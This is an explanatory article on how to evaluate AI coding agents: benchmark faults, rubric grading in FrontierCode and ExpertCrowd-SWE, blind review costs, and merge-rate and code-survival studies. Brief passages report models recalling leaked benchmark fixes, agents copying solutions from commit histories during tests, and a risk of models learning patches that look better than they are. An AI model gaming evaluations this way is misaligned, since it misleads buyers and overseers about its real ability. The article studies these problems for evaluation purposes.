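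To see how common such faults were, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too strict or checked for features the task didn't ask for. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so the audit gives little information about how many bad patches the tests let through.

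A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks, or 34% of the benchmark, to be broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks. The engineers and agents differed most on tests that covered too little, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

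### Leaked answers and training towards the test

Another weakness of SWE-bench Verified is that its tasks and solutions are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment that one fix had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changed line of another fix when given little more than the task's identifier.

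Remembering a fix is especially useful when the tests are unfair. The tests for one task from the web framework Django require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django.

By April 2026, the top score was 93.9%, according to a SWE-bench co-creator's comment on Hacker News. That leaves about 30 tasks unsolved, so the top model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. A strong model could guess some missing names from a project's conventions, but guessing seems unlikely to account for all 50.

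Agents can also look up the answer during the test. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Even if a benchmark hasn't leaked, a developer can raise a model's score by training it to pass similar tests. AI Beat (2026) argues that agents trained this way shouldn't be expected to learn restraint or code quality, because the training rewards neither. Blind review is less exposed to this problem, but a developer could still train a model on engineers' approvals, and the model might learn to write patches that look better than they are.

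Neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-Bench Pro is now a good way to choose between leading models. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified in February 2026 and recommended Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, by which time the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Top models can also have nearly the same score on newer benchmarks with unpublished solutions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models were within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, which has 113 original tasks and hand-written tests.

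### What tests do better than reviewers

Suppose the shop's oldest orders store phone numbers as integers instead of text. A fix that tries to trim spaces from an integer will crash, but an engineer reading the changed lines would have no reason to suspect this. A test that exports one old order will reveal the crash in a second.

Tests also nearly always produce the same result on the same patch, apart from occasional failures caused by the machine or software versions. The shop's engineers found that two people reviewing the same patch often disagree.

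Blind review costs much more than automated grading. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that running GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $7.09 per coding task, or about $1,060 for 150 tasks. Having engineers review each patch twice, at half an hour per review and $150 an hour, adds $22,500. Automated grading therefore makes it practical to repeat every task several times. Vrdoljak and colleagues scored 3,495 runs of seven models. Engineers would have needed about 1,750 hours to review each run once, at half an hour each.

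There is little evidence on how many faults blind reviewers miss. When Cognition audited merged human fixes for FrontierCode 2.0, it found flaws in them, but it doesn't say how many of the fixes it changed were faulty, so its figures don't give a miss rate.

SWE-bench Verified gives an idea of how much expert reviewers can miss. Before admitting a task, OpenAI had three experts independently check it for unfair tests and vague instructions. A later audit still found serious faults in about one task in six. Looking for bugs in a patch is a different job, but it also involves reading code and imagining how it could go wrong.

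In METR's side check on patches that had failed the tests, however, maintainers rarely missed problems the tests had caught, at least when the fixes were small.

The shop can measure how often its reviewers catch bugs by planting some. It could add a known fault to each of ten spare human-written patches and have two engineers review each one. If they catch the fault in 14 of the 20 reviews, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would show whether the engineers need more test output.

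### How FrontierCode grades a patch

With FrontierCode, released in June 2026, Lu and colleagues at Cognition tried to automate the maintainer's judgement as well as the tests. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task.

One example is the logging task, in which Claude Opus 4.8 used the new LOG_WARNING function for only the first line of long warnings. The function also has to print when the user hasn't asked for detailed output, and to put "warning:" in front of each message. FrontierCode has several ways to check a patch like this:

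| Method | How it works | What it could check in the logging task |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Run tests that the agent hasn't seen | Do warnings appear with and without detailed output? |
| Project commands | Run the project's build and style checks | Does the program compile, and is the code formatted correctly? |
| Reversed tests | Run the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail | Would the agent's tests notice if LOG_WARNING were missing? |
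| Scope checks | Limit which files and how many lines may change | Did the agent rewrite anything unrelated to warnings? |
| AI grader | A model compares the patch with a written criterion | Do warnings several lines long use LOG_WARNING throughout? |

Lu and colleagues confirm that the task has a rule about long warnings. The other examples just illustrate the methods.

For more complex tasks, an AI model can adapt the hidden tests to the names used in the patch. This would help with cases like "get_annotation", though the model could make mistakes when adapting the tests.

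A patch scores zero if it fails any blocker, meaning a criterion that would stop a merge. Otherwise its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Claude Opus 4.8's patch printed the right text but scored zero because it broke the rule about long warnings, which is a blocker.

If a patch needs one correction, the maintainer in an ordinary review would probably leave a comment and get a fixed version within minutes. METR's percentage rating could record the original patch as nearly mergeable, whereas FrontierCode gives it the same score as an empty one. FrontierCode's strict rule makes sense for an agent that will work unsupervised, but it understates a model's usefulness to someone willing to ask for one correction.

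Lu and colleagues checked their rubrics unusually carefully before scoring any model. Each author tried to cheat the rubric with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, then wrote a valid but unexpected solution to make sure it would pass. Authors also wrote four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores separated them. These checks target both errors of test-based grading, which are accepting wrong solutions and rejecting valid ones.

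At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led on the 50 hardest tasks with 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Those scores are now of historical interest. In October, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. These are the results it published alongside those from version 1.1:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
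| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the top two from the rest much more clearly. It also includes more criteria for thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug elsewhere in the code.

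### Can buyers trust Cognition's ranking?

Lu and colleagues called FrontierCode's scores "the most accurate ranking currently available". Their main evidence is a figure of 81% from Cognition's own analysis of agents' work, but they use it for two different claims. One is that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions at an 81% lower rate than SWE-Bench Pro. The other is that it makes 81% fewer errors than "other leading benchmarks", counting both wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected.

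A more convincing test would be to have maintainers review a sample of the patches blind and see whether their verdicts match the scores. Lu and colleagues don't report such a test. Some agreement is reasonable to expect because the maintainers' judgement went into the rubrics, but nobody knows how much.

Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the new model as scoring within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 while being 64% cheaper. Silas Alberti, who co-wrote FrontierCode, appears in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), which promotes the use of Claude Fable 5 inside Devin. So Cognition has an interest in its own model's score and a business relationship with Anthropic, whose models it also ranks.

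There's no sign that Cognition rigged its benchmark's results. When it moved the benchmark to version 2.0, SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models, and Cognition published the drop. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, whose score fell just as far, so it probably hadn't tuned SWE-2 to the earlier tasks. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. In Cognition's tests on two outside benchmarks, SWE-2 also led Kimi K3 by 4.5 points on DeepSWE and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.

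The secrecy of FrontierCode's tasks is a bigger problem for buyers. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, and offers the evaluation only to model developers. AI Beat objects that this limits FrontierCode's use as an outside audit. Epoch AI lists the version 1.1 scores but takes them from Cognition. It also notes that models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so the ranking compares model-harness pairs.

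### ExpertCrowd-SWE's tied leaders

Vrdoljak and colleagues published 24 of their 100 tasks and kept the rest private. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote the tasks for codebases they knew. The typical request is about 150 words long, and the typical solution changes 471 lines.

The scoring is more lenient than FrontierCode's. A failed blocker caps the score, for example at 60%, and the score drops to zero only for breaking one of a few absolute rules, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged.

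Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 9.7 points, so the two are statistically tied. But on 14 tasks their scores differed by at least 40 points, with each model ahead on some. Astra earned full marks on all five attempts at 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus, while Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A team that can check several attempts might prefer Opus, and one that wants the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

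Vrdoljak and colleagues say they grade patches the way a maintainer would, but AI graders account for less than 1% of the total weight, and 90 of the tasks rely entirely on automatic checks. Two patches that behave alike can therefore get the same score even if one is much harder to read. This makes the benchmark closer to test-based grading with better tests than to a maintainer's review.

### When does a rubric pay for itself?

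Writing 150 rubrics at 40 hours each takes 6,000 hours, but only has to be done once. Blind review of 150 patches, with two half-hour reviews per patch, takes 150 hours for every model. Writing the rubrics therefore takes less total time than blind review only after about 40 models.

The number of tasks doesn't affect this figure. A rubric takes 40 hours per task and blind review takes one hour per patch, so the answer is 40 models whether there are 30 tasks or 300. It does depend on several assumptions: rubric authors and reviewers are paid the same, automated grading takes no human time, each model makes one attempt per task, and blind review needs no preparation. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

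| Change | Models needed |
|---|---|
| Each patch gets one review instead of two | 80 |
| Each review takes an hour | 20 |
| Engineers review five attempts at every task | 8 |
| Blind review needs ten hours of preparation per task | 30 |
| Engineers spend 20 hours per model checking the AI graders | 46 |

The rubrics also have to stay useful until 40 new models arrive. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 less than five months after the original, so a benchmark may be out of date before then.

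But a public benchmark can reach 40 contestants with only eight models, if it tests each one at five reasoning-effort settings. Lu and colleagues test every model at each of its settings, five times per task. On 150 tasks, 40 contestants would then produce 30,000 patches. At an hour per patch, blind review would take 30,000 hours, five times as long as writing the rubrics.

The shop, by contrast, has only three models to compare, so blind review takes three hours per task, while writing a rubric to FrontierCode's standard takes 40. It could write much simpler rubrics, but it would then have less reason to trust the scores.

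### Do the methods rank models differently?

Human reviewers don't seem to lower every model's score by the same amount, so a buyer who looks only at test results could misjudge how models compare. The clearest evidence is METR's study, which applied both tests and maintainers' judgement to the same models' attempts at the same tasks. GPT-5 ranked second on the tests but fell well behind two models with similar test scores in the maintainers' reviews. The ranking in *Copilot Arena* also differed from those of fixed benchmarks, but those benchmarks used different tasks.

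It's less clear whether rubrics rank models in the same order as blind reviewers do. No published study has applied both to the same patches from current models. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated that without their benchmark's blockers and unbreakable rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would gain the most, at 3.7 points, but the order of the seven models would stay the same. This is only weak evidence that maintainers' standards don't affect rankings, because the benchmark barely measures readability or style.

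The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash show how hard it is to tell why benchmarks disagree. It ranked third on DeepSWE, almost level with the leaders, but sixth of seven on ExpertCrowd-SWE and seventh of eight on FrontierCode 2.0. ExpertCrowd-SWE relies almost entirely on automatic checks, so harder tasks or a different harness are a more likely explanation for the low rank there than working code that maintainers wouldn't like.

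Automated rankings also disagree about Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Besides the results already mentioned, Cognition tested both models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, in which agents work from a command line. A benchmark from Kotlin, the programming language, had results for both in November:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 63.7% | 46.5% | Astra by 17.2 |
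| DeepSWE 1.1, run by Cognition | 74.1% | 67.4% | Astra by 6.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 53.3% | 50.9% | Astra by 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4, run by Cognition | 57.9% | 55.8% | Astra by 2.1 |
| Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index | 62 | 62 | Tied |
| sudo L7 | 31.1% | 32.2% | Fable by 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, run by Cognition | 89.9% | 91.4% | Fable by 1.5 |
| Kotlin | 70.7% | 73.7% | Fable by 3.0 |

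Most of these leads are small enough to be luck. Even the 6.7-point lead on DeepSWE amounts to about eight of its 113 tasks. The ExpertCrowd-SWE result is harder to attribute to luck, because its 95% interval runs from 11.8 to 22.1 points.

The harness may explain part of that gap. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran every model through one platform, while the Kotlin benchmark ran Fable in Claude Code and Astra in Codex. The choice of tasks may also have mattered. Task authors tried out their tasks on Claude Opus 5, and the final set favoured tasks that were hard for leading models. This could have put Fable 5.1 at a disadvantage if it shares Opus 5's weaknesses, although Opus 5.5 still came first.

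Even a single benchmark can produce conflicting rankings. On DeepSWE, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 68% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 72%, while Cognition's table has Astra at 74.1% and Sol at 72.7%. The two companies may have used different settings, harnesses or versions of the benchmark. A buyer who saw only one result could easily think the ranking was settled.

The type of work matters too. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, in which researchers at Berkeley removed the central code from 48 published papers and asked agents to write something better. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 26 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The four-task gap could be luck, but Astra had led Argon by more than 16 points on FrontierCode 2.0.

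The rankings are much more consistent for Claude Opus 5.5. It came first on FrontierCode 2.0, the Kotlin benchmark and FrontierCS 2, and tied for first on ExpertCrowd-SWE. It was third on sudo L7, but within the margin of error of the top two. A team choosing among the ranked models would have good reason to shortlist it.

None of this shows whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest pair, ranks higher. Models with close version numbers can perform very differently. Fable 5.2's pass rate on sudo L7 was 20 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1's, so assuming that the older models' order still holds would be a guess.

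Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check their graders on a sample of runs and publish how often the judge and graders disagree. Cognition could go further and ask maintainers to review FrontierCode patches blind. Reviewing 50 patches from each of the eight models in its October table, with two half-hour reviews per patch, would take 400 hours, a small addition to the thousands of hours that went into the rubrics.

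## Does the model that wins the review also get more work merged?

Blind reviews and rubric scores are mostly based on the finished patch. An engineer who uses a coding agent also answers its questions, waits for it, asks for corrections and maintains the code afterwards. A model that wins the review could therefore still be worse to work with.

### What a finished patch leaves out

The ticket for the shop's export bug doesn't mention whether staff need to know that a phone number is missing. One model might ask before starting, while another guesses. If both write an empty cell, reviewers see two equal patches. If the guess is wrong, they reject the patch, though one question could have prevented the mistake. The model that asks may even do worse in a blind trial, because nobody is there to answer.

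A single verdict also can't show how a model responds to criticism, and neither can METR's estimates of how long a person would need to repair a patch. Corrections are a normal part of the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Watanabe and colleagues that developers merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half only after human revision.

Speed and price matter too, though the price of the model can be a small part of a task's total cost. Suppose Model A costs $7 per task and takes up 40 minutes of an engineer's time, including corrections, while Model B costs $2 and takes up 55 minutes. If the engineer's time costs $150 an hour, a finished task costs $107 with Model A and $139.50 with Model B.

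### How often people accept each agent's work

Public merge records cover far more work than any blind trial. They aren't blind, because reviewers can often see which agent did the work. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, studied 7,156 pull requests, nearly all from the first seven months of 2025:

| Agent | Pull requests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% |
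| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% |

The type of task affected acceptance as much as the agent did. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features, a 16-point gap that is about the same as the one between Codex and Devin. Across all common task types, acceptance ranged from 84.0% for routine chores to 55.4% for performance improvements.

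Differences in workload can therefore make one agent rank above another that is equally good. Suppose projects accept 82.1% of each agent's documentation work and 66.1% of its feature work. If documentation makes up 80% of one agent's work and 20% of the other's, and features make up the rest, their overall acceptance rates will be 78.9% and 69.3%.

Pinna and colleagues therefore compared pairs of agents within each type of task. Only six of 64 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and five of those concerned bug fixes. Projects accepted 83.0% of Codex's fixes, 80.4% of Cursor's and 45.6% of Devin's. The gap between Codex and Devin is more than twice the gap between documentation and features, so task type isn't always a bigger influence than the choice of agent.

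### Why merge rates can't rank models

Even the gap on bug fixes doesn't show that Devin ran on a worse model. The agents worked for different people in different projects, and users chose which tasks to give them. If developers trust the strongest model with their hardest problems, its merge rate may fall as a result.

The products also differ in when they open a pull request. Copilot can open a draft on its own, while Codex opens one only after a person approves the work (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*). Work that a Codex user discards before then is never recorded. In the paper's sample, the median time from opening to merging a Codex pull request was half a minute, which is too short for an independent review. About three quarters of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks,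 and many of these repositories were probably personal projects.

Pinna and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only pull requests with a review or comment from someone other than the creator. But a comment may have nothing to do with the quality of the code.

Some projects accept more agent work than others. Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Acceptance rose from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests that the repository had already merged. The researchers then re-ran 30 merged fixes and found that only 18 delivered the promised improvement. Three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample wasn't random, since every fix in it also changed a test, but it shows that a merge can be weak evidence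 that a patch works.

Pooled merge rates can put two models in a misleading order. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), developers merged 91.7% of pull requests naming Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those naming Claude Fable 5, on seven Wednesdays in July and August. The difference was statistically significant, but when Hua compared the two models within the same developer and repository, Opus's lead shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer significant. Much of the original lead probably came from differences in which developers used each model and in which repositories.

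### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Hua's main analysis uses an interruption in access to Fable 5 that developers didn't choose. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, suspended it on June 12 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). The strongest model still available was Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. If using Fable 5 led to more merged work, its users' merge rate should have fallen during the suspension and recovered afterwards.

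Claude Code normally adds a line naming the model to each commit, and some developers copy it into their pull request descriptions. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and a control group of 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Hua measured whether their pull requests were merged within seven days.

The analysis uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same period. It controls for each developer's usual merge rate and for anything that affected everyone on a given day. The main estimate is the average for the two periods with Fable 5 minus the value for the suspension period. It assumes that the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel without the suspension.

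Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models, comparing the same developers' work in the week before and the week after. This part covers 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The newer models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The results, with 95% intervals, were:

| Outcome | Access to Fable 5 | Upgrade to a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
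| Merged within an hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
| Merged pull requests per week | Not estimated | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |
| Failed an automated check | Not estimated | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

None of these changes is statistically significant. As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5's release, when nobody had the model either. That difference was −2.6 points, larger than the main estimate, though it could also be due to chance.

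The group didn't always use Fable 5 when it had access. The model appeared in 82% of the group's pull requests during its first three days, but in only 27% after it came back. Allowing for this raises the estimate to 2.7 points per pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Hua's figures also imply that, compared with the suspension, the merge rate was only about 0.7 points higher when most of the group's work used Fable 5, and about 2.2 points higher when little of it did. If the model were causing the increase, we would expect a larger rise when the group used it more, but both numbers are imprecise.

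The data have other weaknesses. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in the description, and the suspension analysis covers about 7% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests. The first period lasted three days, and the last included a US holiday and a temporary cap on how much of their allowance subscribers could use on Fable 5. The upgrade results don't have these timing problems, but developers chose when to upgrade.

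### Why better patches might not raise the merge rate

In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from Hua's data, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The merge rate therefore measures whether developers were satisfied with work they had requested, which is a much weaker test than a blind review by a maintainer.

The merge rate also had little room to improve. In the week before an upgrade, developers who later switched got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and 84% of these developers had every one merged, so a better model couldn't raise their rate. Hua looked separately at developers with at least one unmerged pull request and found no gain, but the interval ran from −6.9 to +4.3 points, which doesn't rule out a gain.

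Developers can also repair a poor patch before they merge it. Suppose one model's first attempt is acceptable 60% of the time and another's 40%. If developers fix nearly all the rest, both models will have merge rates of about 95%. The merge rate won't show that the weaker model's users did more work.

A real improvement could also be too small to see in the overall acceptance rate. If a stronger model raised acceptance by eight points in the tenth of pull requests that somebody else approved, and changed nothing elsewhere, the overall rate would rise by 0.8 points. The interval for Fable 5 includes a rise of that size, as does the interval for the upgrades after Hua subtracts the change among developers who didn't switch (−3.1 to +0.9).

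Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. This seems plausible, since pull request descriptions gave no sign that developers set harder tasks after an upgrade. If it's right, a blind comparison on difficult tickets could find a real difference between models that has little effect on a team's routine work.

The null result is still evidence against large gains for these developers. If better patches had saved them a lot of time, they might have finished more work, but the data rule out an increase of more than about 10% in weekly merges after an upgrade. They could have spent any time they saved on something else, which Hua couldn't observe.

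There also seems to be no published blind review of Fable 5 against Opus 4.8. Hua's study tests whether a higher benchmark score leads to more merged work, but it is still unknown whether winning a blind review does.

### How long agent-written code lasts

A patch can look fine when it is merged and cause trouble later. Researchers study this by measuring how long added lines stay unchanged (survival) and how much of the code people soon rewrite (churn).

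Popescu and colleagues compared code from five agents with human code three days, one week and three weeks after a pull request's first commit. Human commits were slightly more likely to keep all their added lines than commits from any of the agents, and agent code had slightly more churn. Because the intervals began at the first commit, some of the changes may be corrections that developers made before merging.

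In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) measured how long code went unmodified after it was merged, and reached a different result. They followed nearly 650,000 lines in 215 repositories for at least five months, comparing agent and human code within the same repository. At any given time, a line written by an agent was about 17% less likely to be modified than one written by a human. The advantage came from assistants that developers supervise, mainly Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code lasted about as long as human code.

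This result depends on giving every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues give the example of 100 pull requests, one of which adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody changes them. In this example, 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests are later changed. When the researchers weighted every line equally in their real data, the difference between agents and people was no longer significant.

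*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), by the same researchers, reports 88 versions of the analysis. Code from supervised assistants generally lasted longer than human code, though often not significantly so. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three found this when the analysis accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same repository, and shuffling the labels produced at least as many.

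Survival isn't the same as quality, either. People change good code to add features, and may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it or dares to touch it. The reason for a change is more informative. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code. Another study, by Xia and Miller, found clearly more corrective work on agent code, but Rahman and colleagues found that this result depends on how the analyst classifies commits.

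These studies cover agents from 2025 and compare them with people, so they can't show which current model writes the most durable code.

### Can the next developer extend it?

A more direct test of maintainability is to have a different developer add another feature to the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI*, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to 75 other developers, who extended them without AI.

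The new developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the code written without AI. Individual times varied so much that the 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the AI-assisted code may not have been faster to extend. Test coverage was about 70% in both groups, and average scores on an automated measure of code quality were 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10.

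Some differences appeared only when the second developer started work, so a reviewer who saw only the first patch would have had to predict them. Of the developers who received AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated function worse, compared with 31% of the others. But they were also more likely to remove such complexity, so that the automated measure no longer flagged it (20% against 9%).

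The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase but got 75. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the completion times were estimates. The data are from late 2024 and early 2025, when participants mostly used Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor as assistants and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

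A team could use the same design to compare two models' patches, but 128 engineers working two and a half hours each at $150 an hour would cost $48,000.

### What to record alongside the verdicts

The shop can learn much of what a single verdict misses by continuing its trial after the blind verdicts are in. A script sends one reviewer's comments back to the model and returns the revised patch under the same number, for up to three rounds. The script should also hold every reply until the next morning, so that a fast model doesn't give itself away. For each patch, the shop records:

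- the number of rounds before the reviewer accepts it, or that the reviewer never does
- the minutes that engineers spend reading, commenting and making repairs
- the agent's working time and cost, including failed attempts
- any questions the agent asks, and whether the answers change the patch

The results must include patches that never become acceptable. Otherwise, a model that never solves hard tickets could seem faster than one that eventually solves them.

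The shop needs new tickets to follow code after a merge, because its engineers have already fixed the old ones. It should assign each ticket to a model at random, so that nobody can give the easy ones to a favourite model. Someone other than the person running the agent should decide whether to merge, and the shop should record who made the decision.

Reverts are worth recording, but they are too rare to rank models. In Hua's data, developers reverted only 0.3% of the Fable 5 users' merged pull requests within 30 days. Distinguishing that from a rate twice as high would take about 7,800 merged pull requests per model. Later bug fixes to the same code should be more common. If 30% of one model's patches needed a fix within 90 days and 15% of another's did, about 120 tickets per model would usually be enough to detect the difference. The shop should count each patch once, no matter how many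 lines it adds.

After 90 days, the vendor may have replaced the model, so these records are more useful for deciding how carefully to review agents' code than for choosing between two current models.
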